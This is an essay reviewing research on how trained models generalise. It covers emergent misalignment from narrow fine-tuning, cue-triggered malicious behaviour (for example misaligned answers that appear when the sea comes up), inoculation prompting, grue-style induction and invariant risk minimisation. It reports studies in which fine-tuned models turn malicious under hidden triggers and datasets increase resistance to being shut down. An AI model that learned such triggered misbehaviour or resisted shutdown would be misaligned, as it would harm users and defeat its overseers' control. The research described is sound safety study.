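Many researchers think fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment by strengthening a malicious persona that the model acquired in pretraining. In support of this, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found internal features associated with such personas and could change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them.

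In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary generalisation from the training data explains the effect better. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between a model's representation of each of 822 test questions and its average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest questions tended to get the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

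The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues wrote the same content as programming tasks instead of requests for advice, it caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. The standard test questions look more like requests for advice, so this result also fits an explanation based on closeness.

The correlation of −0.73 would be weaker for single questions, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best layer of each model. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on single questions afterwards, and could account for 20% to 50% of the variation. So the model's earlier state and its distance from the data partly predict how far a behaviour will spread.

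Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models prompted to be evil. The fine-tuned models were less malicious on questions further from the training data, while the prompted models showed no consistent pattern. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the persona account. The result does count against a complete change of character, but a persona that fine-tuning made more likely in some contexts than in others could still produce the fading. The prompted models differ because an instruction to be evil applies to every question, so its effect should not be expected to fade with distance from the training data.

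A better argument against a single evil persona is that different datasets produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues had noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful things. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied this more systematically with eight open models and 13 datasets. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different scores on the individual behaviours. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

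Domingues and colleagues say it is still unclear why the effects of narrow training spread so widely, because researchers have tested each explanation with different data, models and training methods. The explanations are also partly compatible. Characters learned in pretraining could make a broad rule easy to learn, and closeness to the training data could determine where the rule applies.

### Rules tied to incidental cues

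Chat models sometimes tie a behaviour to a feature of the data that nobody meant to be important, instead of taking the broad rule. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, attribute this to the way developers assemble training data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the questions in the set that teaches a model to correct false claims share a distinctive style, the model may learn to correct anyone who writes in that style.

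In the clearest example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a rebuttal. In another example, GPT-5.1 turned a user's list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days into a computer program, apparently because the list repeated the word "if".

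Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search for failures, so their results do not measure how often ordinary users encountered them. The companies have also released newer models since. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of per cent of the answers. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, had published its training data, so the researchers could trace many of its failures to specific patterns in that data, some as simple as an unnoticed correlation.

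Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can learn a broad rule and tie it to an incidental cue. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The safe recipes are counterexamples to "always be harmful", and the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The data fit both "poison fish recipes" and "be malicious whenever the sea comes up" equally well. The model learned something closer to the second rule, although it usually behaved well even when the sea came up.

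They found the same with mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The coding format in the table was an instruction to give each answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

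A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have concluded that the helpful conversations had solved the problem. Training on them after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in the coding format only 0.41% of the time, but that was still about ten times its rate on ordinary questions.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a behaviour stays tied to its cue. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One behaviour was mentioning goblins, a habit that had spread through an OpenAI chatbot after training rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona.

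Zhao and colleagues defined narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. They also measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default state. Behaviours learned under prompts farther from the default tended to be narrower, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and the goblin behaviour learned under it appeared under many other prompts.

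An intervention suggests that distance from the default is at least part of the cause. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The sycophancy's narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier step. Narrowness fell less for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contain a behaviour they don't want. In inoculation prompting, they give the training examples an instruction that asks for this behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two 2025 papers describe the method, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

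The instruction changes which rules fit the data. Without it, insecure code is very unlikely to come from a helpful assistant. If the prompt asks for malicious behaviour, an assistant that follows instructions might well produce the same code, so the data favour a malicious speaker less strongly. The classroom requests in the original experiment had a similar effect. Training also has little left to change if the model already obeys the instruction.

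Wichers and colleagues tested this idea by training a model on answers that were playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as one trained with a neutral prompt, but hardly any briefer. Training prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training usually suppressed it more afterwards.

Another possible explanation is that the instruction acts as a cue. If the same sentence appears in every training example, like the red pixel in the cat-and-dog photographs, a model may learn to show the behaviour only when the sentence is there. Removing it would then suppress anything learned in training, whether wanted or not. The results of Zhao and colleagues make this plausible, because prompts unrelated to goblins also limited how far the goblin behaviour spread. But a simple cue effect would have suppressed playfulness along with brevity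 in the experiment by Wichers and colleagues, and only brevity was suppressed. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the data and the prompt.

Some cue in the prompt can often still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models behaved well by default, but "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar models with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

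In another experiment, the inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters later brought the unwanted character back in a substantial share of answers. The models seem to have learned a condition that depends on the prompt's wording as well as its meaning.

Training a model on its own answers weakened these effects. In one test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original inoculation prompt, it then gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and about 22% of the time if another model had written them. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer caused any misalignment when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers.

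Inoculation also requires developers to know what they are trying to prevent. Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect it would work on their datasets, but few people would anticipate that teaching a model the names of birds could make it act as if it were in the nineteenth century.

### Predicting the rule in advance

Researchers can make some predictions about a model once they have measured similar ones. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their lines to all but one of their models, then used those lines to predict the remaining one. The median *R*² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. But this method requires the model's rate of the behaviour on the training subject, so it only works after fine-tuning.

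In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before any training, whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure, such as deception. The test used datasets that the forecasting systems had not learned from and the five most capable of the study's 17 models. Leading language models that only read some of the data had AUC scores between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

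A combined system did better, with an AUC of 0.80. It uses a language model to score how coherently and how broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model being fine-tuned showed it beforehand.

The gain is still modest. The system's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.134. The failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove risky training examples, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

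*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and language models could identify the side effects of training data. Machine-learning researchers saw ordinary-looking datasets, each of which had changed a model's behaviour outside the dataset's subject, and chose which of eight behaviours had become more common. They chose a correct one in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets had increased several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often chose resistance to being shut down, which about two-thirds of the datasets had increased.

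The same model was right only 48.8% of the time in a balanced test by Chen and colleagues, where guessing would score 50%. Everyone in Ye and colleagues' study knew that each dataset had a side effect and chose from a short list, whereas forecasters in Chen and colleagues' study had to judge whether a particular effect would occur at all. A developer about to fine-tune a model has a harder task than the forecasters in Ye and colleagues' study, because the developer must predict side effects without knowing whether there will be any and without a list of possible ones.

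Some side effects may also be impossible to predict from the data alone. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models again on the same datasets, some of the effects did not recur.

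## Causes, sampling and stability across environments

Simplicity, similarity and entrenchment are all ways of sorting good predicates from bad ones. Some philosophers think the mistake is in the inference and that grue is an acceptable predicate. A pollster who questions only people leaving a church should not conclude that everyone goes to church, even though "goes to church" is an acceptable predicate. On this view, projecting grue is a similar mistake, because whether a stone is grue depends on whether it was sampled.

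### Would the emeralds still have been grue?

The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed the best-known version in 1975. Suppose everything in a sample has a property *G* and a feature *F*, such as being examined before *t*. According to Jackson, if we know that the sampled things would not have been *G* without being *F*, the sample gives no support for expecting *G* in things without *F*.

An emerald that someone examined last year and found green would still have been green if nobody had ever examined it. It would not have been grue, though, because an unexamined green stone is bleen. The same test explains why a diner who has only seen cooked lobsters should not expect the ones in the sea to be red. "Red" is an ordinary, well-entrenched colour word, but the lobsters the diner saw would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

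Jackson's condition allows some bad inferences. Corfield's term "emeraphire" covers emeralds observed before *t* and sapphires not observed before *t*. All the observed emeraphires are green and would have been green even if they had not been observed, so the condition allows the conclusion that all emeraphires are green, which implies that the sapphires among them are green. Here, whether a stone is an emeraphire depends on the sampling. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to cover the class as well as the predicate.

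Thorn and Schurz (2024) raise a harder problem in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*. Every stone in the sample can be described in such detail that no other stone fits, and a predicate can then be defined that applies to anything that fits one of these descriptions or is blue. The predicate passes the test because each sampled stone would have fitted its description whether or not anyone had sampled it, yet projecting the predicate means predicting that all other stones are blue. The function *f*′, which reverses a classifier's answers outside the training set, passes the test in the same way if its definition lists the training images pixel by pixel.

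### Freitag's urn

Freitag (2016), in *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*, looks instead at why we believe our evidence. Suppose we have drawn 99 balls from an urn of 100 and all were plastic, but we know the last ball is wooden. Someone argues as follows.

1. Each of the 99 balls is plastic, so each is "plastic or blue".
2. By induction, the last ball is also plastic or blue.
3. It isn't plastic, so it is blue.

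The argument would prove equally well that the last ball is radioactive. Steps 1 and 3 are valid deductions, so the fault must be in step 2. According to Freitag, step 2 fails because we believe the balls are "plastic or blue" only because they are plastic, and we already know that "plastic" doesn't extend to the last ball. Freitag calls such a projection *derivatively defeated*. If we had also seen that the balls were blue, we would have had a separate reason for the belief and could have projected it.

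Grue fails in the same way. We believe that the examined emeralds are grue only because we have seen that they are green and know that they are in the sample. The evidence for grue therefore depends on being in the sample, a property that nobody can project because it is true of every sampled stone and false of all the others. We would still believe the stones were green if we forgot that they were a sample, so the evidence for green does not depend on that property.

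Thorn and Schurz object to Freitag's rule with the case of Tamara, who examines emeralds with a sensor that detects only whether a stone is grue. The sensor shows that every stone is grue, but Tamara doesn't know whether *t* has passed. Tamara then learns that the time is exactly *t*, and works out that the stones are green. This belief depends on the stones having been examined before *t*, while the belief that they are grue does not, so under the rule Tamara should project grue. Thorn and Schurz think Tamara should project green, as anyone else would.

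The objection matters for trained models because a network is in Tamara's position when its developers encode stones as grue or bleen. In *Ranks for the Riddle?*, Freitag and Zinke restate the solution in ranking theory, a formal account of how firmly people hold beliefs, and find a related gap. The theory does not explain the values the solution needs.

### The grue speaker's counterfactuals

A grue speaker can also reject Jackson's claims about what would have happened, and hold that an emerald examined before *t* would have been blue if nobody had examined it. It would then still have been grue but not green, so by Jackson's condition we should not project green. Adina Roskies and Dorst have both raised objections of this kind. We seem to need to know which properties extend to unexamined emeralds before we can say what an unexamined emerald would have looked like.

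Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, separates two versions of the objection. In one, the grue speaker thinks that a stone's colour really depends on whether someone looks at it. Warren replies that we have good reasons to reject this, because it conflicts with our whole scientific account of colour, which rests on evidence from much more than emeralds.

In the other version, the grue speaker agrees with us about the physical facts but judges similarity differently. On a common theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in those most similar to ours. A grue speaker could count a world where the unexamined stone is blue as more similar to ours than one where it is green. Warren answers that such a speaker no longer means what we mean by "would", and will be disappointed if they rely on the new meaning, because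 after *t* they will infer that a newly examined emerald is blue and then see that it is green.

Neither reply gives a reason that is independent of earlier inductions. The first raises the same riddle about optics and chemistry, which people also learned before *t*, and the second relies on an observation that nobody can make before *t*. Freitag's rule may be less vulnerable to this objection. In *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue* (2019), Freitag replies to Dorst that the rule concerns which of our beliefs depend on which others, and does not require beliefs about what emeralds would have been like. But Tamara's case shows that these dependences vary with how a person gets the evidence.

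Jackson's test is still useful to someone who accepts ordinary science and only wants to know whether a particular sample supports a particular conclusion. Developers of trained models are usually in that position.

### Random samples and stable properties

Thorn and Schurz state the sampling view statistically, with two conditions. The sampling must be random, so that every possible sample of a given size is equally likely. The objects must also have "domain stability", which roughly means that choosing a different sample would not have changed the objects.

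They simulated drawing 100 objects from 10,000. When half the objects had a property, which is the worst case, its frequency in the sample differed from its overall frequency by just under 4 percentage points on average. They also tried a grue-like property, "green and sampled, or not green and not sampled". If all 10,000 objects are green, all 100 in the sample have this property and none of the others do, so its frequency is 100% in the sample and 1% overall.

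The result would reverse if the simulation first fixed which objects had the grue-like property and then let their colours depend on the sample. Thorn and Schurz exclude this because green is intrinsic, meaning it concerns how an object is in itself and not how it relates to other things. They base this claim on common sense and science and do not try to convince a sceptic.

Goodman's example also fails the first condition. An emerald mined in 2031 had no chance of appearing in a notebook completed before 2030. Training data often have the same defect. The pneumonia networks learned from images sampled from two hospital systems, so the sample could not have included any image from Indiana.

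Jackson's question shows what was wrong with using the metal token in those images to predict pneumonia. If a Mount Sinai patient had gone to the NIH hospital instead, the lungs would have looked much the same but the token would have looked different. The token predicted pneumonia only because the researchers had combined images from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Corfield points out more generally that when we think certain inputs cause an output, we are more willing to expect their relation to hold when the other inputs change.

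But answering Jackson's question requires knowledge of hospitals, and a network receives only pixels. Developers can instead train it on data from several hospitals and look for relations that are the same in all of them.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method. They call each separately collected dataset, such as data from one hospital, country or year, an environment. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which discards information about what changes from one source to another. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, while the shape of a cow presumably indicates a cow equally well in both.

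A small example connects stability with causation. Suppose a quantity *Y* equals its cause *X*₁ plus some noise, and an effect *X*₂ equals *Y* plus some further noise. Let *X*₁ and the first noise have variance σ², which differs between environments, and let the second noise have variance 1. The best prediction of *Y* from the cause alone is always *X*₁ itself. The best prediction from both is

*X*₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²*X*₂/(σ² + 1).

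This puts a weight of 0.91 on the effect when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when σ² is 20, while only the rule based on the cause stays the same across environments. With these weights, ordinary training would rely mostly on the effect, and its predictions would be poor in an environment where σ² was small or something interfered with *X*₂.

In the general method, Φ is a function that turns an input into features, *w* is a classifier that uses those features, and *R*ᵉ is the average error in environment *e*. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the Φ and *w* that

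minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that *w* is the best classifier for those features in every training environment.

This is hard to solve because each environment adds an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version therefore fixes *w* at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [*R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ(d*R*ᵉ(*w*Φ)/d*w*)²], with the derivative taken at *w* = 1.

The derivative shows whether scaling all the outputs up or down slightly would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the training objective adds a penalty, weighted by λ.

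### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then switched a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that recognised every digit would be right 75% of the time. They also gave each class a colour, red or green. A picture's colour matched its label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

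To see how the penalty treats these features, let the label, shape and colour each be 1 or −1, and measure error by the squared difference between the output and the label. If the output is *k* times the colour, the average error is

*k*² − 2*k*ρ + 1,

where ρ is the average of colour times label. This average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first environment and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second. The derivative in the penalty is 2*k*(*k* − ρ). Apart from the useless choice *k* = 0, it is zero only when *k* is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so no single *k* avoids the penalty. For shape, the average is 0.5 in both environments, and *k* = 0.5 avoids it completely. With a large enough λ, training should therefore choose shape, although colour is the better predictor in both training environments.

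The table gives the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM did nearly as well as a network given no colour information, but it needed well-chosen settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), these came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,000.

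### Tests against ordinary training

The most damaging comparison was *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed IRM. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, always testing on an environment absent from training. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training environments, IRM averaged 66.0% and ordinary training 67.0%.

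Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary training was better than most earlier versions. It used a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). On one dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best previously published specialised method. They point out that the other methods might also improve with the same care.

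The result on the coloured digits depended on how the researchers chose the settings. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three choices of unseen environment.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

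IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers could consult the test environment, which developers normally cannot do. When the reversed colours are the unseen case, colour is the better guide in both training environments. Choosing settings by their accuracy there therefore favours those that let the network use colour, which counteracts IRM's penalty. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists scores on the reversed colours alone of 21.1% for ordinary training and 21.5% for IRM. None of 12 other established methods exceeded 27.6%, though the paper's own method reached 59.9%.

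### How many environments it takes

The theory is also less encouraging than the first experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the stable relation in a linear problem with *d* inputs if it has more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* sufficiently different environments, where *r* is the number of independent features it keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, the guarantee requires more than 100 environments. They considered this pessimistic because two had often been enough in practice. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

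*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) shows that, in a linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are dimensions in which the misleading features vary. Otherwise, a predictor that uses some of those features can meet IRM's condition and have a lower training error than the one that ignores them.

For nonlinear models, they constructed a rival, much like *f*′, that gives the same answers as the best stable predictor on all but a small fraction *p* of the training observations. In a sufficiently different environment, the rival can rely on misleading features. Only that fraction can make its error rate vary between the training environments, so the variance is at most *p*²/4. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is 0.00000025, which is too small to notice.

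The practical version of IRM has a further weakness, because its penalty depends only on whether rescaling the whole output would reduce the error. Suppose shape is right 90% of the time in every environment, colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and their errors are independent. An output of 0.625 times the shape plus 0.331 times the colour then has no penalty in either environment and a lower squared error than any output based on shape alone, so it scores better under IRM however large λ is. If colour is right only 10% of the time in a new environment, the squared error of this output is 0.76, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.36 for the best output based on shape. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) identified this kind of failure in a similar two-feature problem and reproduced it with neural networks on coloured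 digits.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in 2025 that popular benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts. If they are right, ordinary training's good results on those benchmarks are little evidence of how it handles cases like the reversed colours. A 2026 speech-recognition study by Ginjala and colleagues offers inconclusive evidence that varied data can help without any special objective. So there is still no good evidence that a general-purpose method can find the stable relations by itself, and the choice of data seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

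### Choosing what may vary

The developer has to decide what counts as an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that comparing two random halves of a dataset is uninformative, because they have the same distribution, and that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation the developer wants to find. In their theory, an environment is valid if the label's causes still predict the label in the same way on average. To apply this definition, the developer needs some idea of which changes do not alter that relation.

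IRM has no built-in preference for shape over colour. It favoured shape in the coloured digits because the researchers decided to vary how often colour was right across the training environments. If they had instead made colour right 75% of the time in both environments and varied how often shape was right, from 80% to 90%, the same calculation would have favoured colour and rejected shape. If they had left shape as it was and made colour right 85% of the time in both environments, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting colour and would still have failed when the colours reversed.

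Data augmentation also requires a decision about which features are irrelevant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features, since a network trained on recoloured copies of each image learns to ignore colour. A developer who recolours photographs of cows is assuming that colour is irrelevant to whether something is a cow. Recolouring would be a mistake in a dataset of emeralds and sapphires, where colour helps distinguish the two.

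Goodman's riddle therefore also applies to stability, since we still have to ask in which respects nature is stable. Suppose the gemmologist treats mines in Colombia, Zambia and Brazil as three environments. Every emerald examined there before *t* is both green and grue, so adding more mines would not distinguish the two hypotheses. The cat-and-dog classifier has the same problem if the corner pixel is red in every environment, because *x* and *x* ⊕ *y* are then equally stable.

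But this question is narrower than the original one. One environment with yellow corners and correct labels is enough to show that *x* ⊕ *y* is unstable. Checking for stability can miss a rival function that differs from the intended one only in respects that no environment varies, but developers can often think of such a respect and vary it. For example, if they suspect that a network relies on the metal token, they can take X-rays with a different token or collect images from a third hospital.

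Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call all assumptions about stability untestable and compare them to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody can prove but nobody has so far refuted. That seems too strong for specific assumptions. An experiment could easily refute the assumption that the token makes no difference, for example. They are right about the broader assumption that the next environment will differ from the earlier ones only in ways the developers have allowed for. In the emerald case, the environments differ in the date of first examination, and nobody can collect data from after *t* until *t* has passed.

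## When a model's past success supports trust on new inputs

Developers usually recommend a model by citing its past performance. Concluding from this that the model is reliable means generalising from tested inputs to untested ones. Every correct answer the model has given also fits a grue-like rival hypothesis, that the model is reliable on inputs like those tested so far and unreliable on the rest.

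The rival hypothesis is far-fetched for emeralds but often true for models. The pneumonia networks, for example, did well on new images from the hospitals that supplied their training data but worse on images from Indiana.

### The argument from a track record

The argument from past success goes as follows.

1. The model gave the right answer on all 1,000 inputs in a test.
2. Those inputs were a random sample from a distribution *D*.
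3. The model is therefore probably right on nearly all inputs from *D*.
4. New inputs will be relevantly similar to inputs from *D*.
5. The model will therefore probably be right on nearly all new inputs.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by ordinary statistics. Goodman's riddle arises at step 4, because any two inputs are alike in some respects and different in others. An X-ray from a new hospital may show the same kind of lungs as the earlier X-rays but a different metal token, and we can't tell from the test results whether the model relies on the lungs or the token.

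Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls reasons of this kind "brute inductive considerations" and argues that they cannot on their own justify belief in a model's reliability. Deep learning's overall record doesn't justify it, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. A particular model's record is better evidence, but two models with equally good records may behave differently in use, and scientists cannot easily inspect them to find out why.

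Step 2 can also be doubtful. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan ask whether anyone can still test a model on unseen data if its training text covers virtually the whole internet, and whether such a model's training distribution has a clear boundary.

### What 1,000 correct answers exclude

Suppose a function is wrong on 0.1% of *D* and right on the rest. Each random test has a 99.9% chance of missing the errors, so the chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After seeing 1,000 correct results, someone who initially thought this function and a perfect one equally likely should give the perfect one a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%.

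If a shift then makes such inputs half of all cases, the function will be wrong half the time.

If a model errs on one input in 1,000, about 3,000 random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it errs on only one in a million, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance, and if the test distribution *D* never produces the inputs that cause errors, no number of tests drawn from it will find one. Even finding an error may not help much, because developers who see one mistake in 1,000 answers will report an accuracy of 99.9% and may well be satisfied.

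Duede also distrusts test scores because inputs that are individually rare can be common together. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual input, each making up 0.01% of cases. They account for 10% of all cases, but a test of 1,000 inputs will miss about 90% of the kinds.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test to choose the model. Grote and colleagues stress that developers can use a test set only once. A developer who tries ten functions, each of which fails on a different 0.1% of inputs, has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes all 1,000 tests.

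### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on a *contract*, an explicit statement of how a model should behave that observations could falsify. An ordinary held-out test checks only a contract about average performance on the training distribution. Stress tests check others:

- *Stratified* tests compare performance between groups within ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types.
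- *Shifted* tests measure average performance on data from a changed distribution, such as images from a different camera.
- *Contrastive* tests alter individual inputs and check whether the output changes in unexpected ways.

These tests work well when the testers know which kinds of input to try. One input from the rare set exposes a function that has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. For a contrastive test, the testers may not need to know the right answer. If changing a corner pixel from red to yellow changes the model's answer from "cat" to "dog", at least one of the two answers is wrong, whichever animal the photograph shows.

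A model that passes could still be wrong in a way nobody tested. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that, during development, diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. A shifted test with badly lit images would probably have revealed the problem, but someone would have had to think of varying the lighting.

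### Agreement between retrained models

Comparing several trained models can reveal problems that nobody thought of, and it doesn't require correct labels for the new inputs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on the training distribution and on a shifted one. When the networks' accuracies in the two settings lay close to a straight line on the probit scale, so did their rates of agreement, and the two lines were almost the same.

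This gives a way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data:

1. Measure how often pairs of networks agree on the old data and on the new data.
2. Fit a line to these rates on the probit scale.
3. Use the line to convert a network's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data.

For satellite images from later years, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A network with 60% accuracy on the old images has a probit score of 0.253. The line predicts a score of 0.121 on the later images, or 54.8% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 53.1%.

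The table compares a refined version of this method with one based on each network's confidence in its answers. Errors are average differences from the true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shifted data | *R*² of the agreement line | Error using agreement | Error using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remake of CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Remake of ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
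| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

The method is least accurate where the agreement rates don't lie on a line, and developers can check for this without labels, which is an advantage over a test score alone. But Baek and colleagues accept that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions, and this one assumes that the two lines match. They found that match in neural networks but not in other kinds of model, and they don't know why it occurs.

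The match also depends on how the models came to differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lightly fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained image model and estimated their accuracy on corrupted images. When the copies differed in the random starting weights of their final layer, the estimates were off by an average of 14.6% of the true value. When the copies differed only in the order of their training data, the error was 37.0%, because the copies agreed too often on the new images. A developer who picked the wrong source of randomness would overestimate accuracy. The researchers found out which source worked by checking the estimates against labels.

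*ODP-Bench* tested ten methods of predicting accuracy, including this one, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods did well on artificial corruptions such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts, the kind most users will meet. The line can even slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on shifted data when enough of the training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them anyway.

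Agreement between models doesn't reveal a rival rule that all of them have learned, as happened with the CoinRun agents. Comparing models from different companies also helps little if those models have become alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that excess agreement between pairs of language models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026. Agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate but stayed far below the agreement between models.

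### Training models to disagree

Developers can train functions to differ from one another instead of hoping that retraining will produce different ones. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of training photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One classifier could classify by the animal and another by the background, and a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

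Their method trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data. The heads must also give statistically independent answers on a set of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, so that knowing one head's answer reveals nothing about another's. The method requires independence rather than just rewarding disagreement because one head could disagree by reversing the other's answers, as *f*′ reverses *f*, while using the same features. Independence rules this out, since a reversed answer reveals the original.

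The developers then label the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that predicts the most labels correctly. This takes few labels. For example, if one of sixteen candidate functions is right, and each chosen input splits the remaining candidates evenly, four labels are enough to find it.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs in which every water bird in the training set had a water background and every land bird a land background. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, the chosen head was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. With four labels from the new distribution, the method also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On the pictures of a digit above a vehicle, where ordinary training uses only the digit, its accuracy was over 75%, and one label was enough to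 choose the better head.

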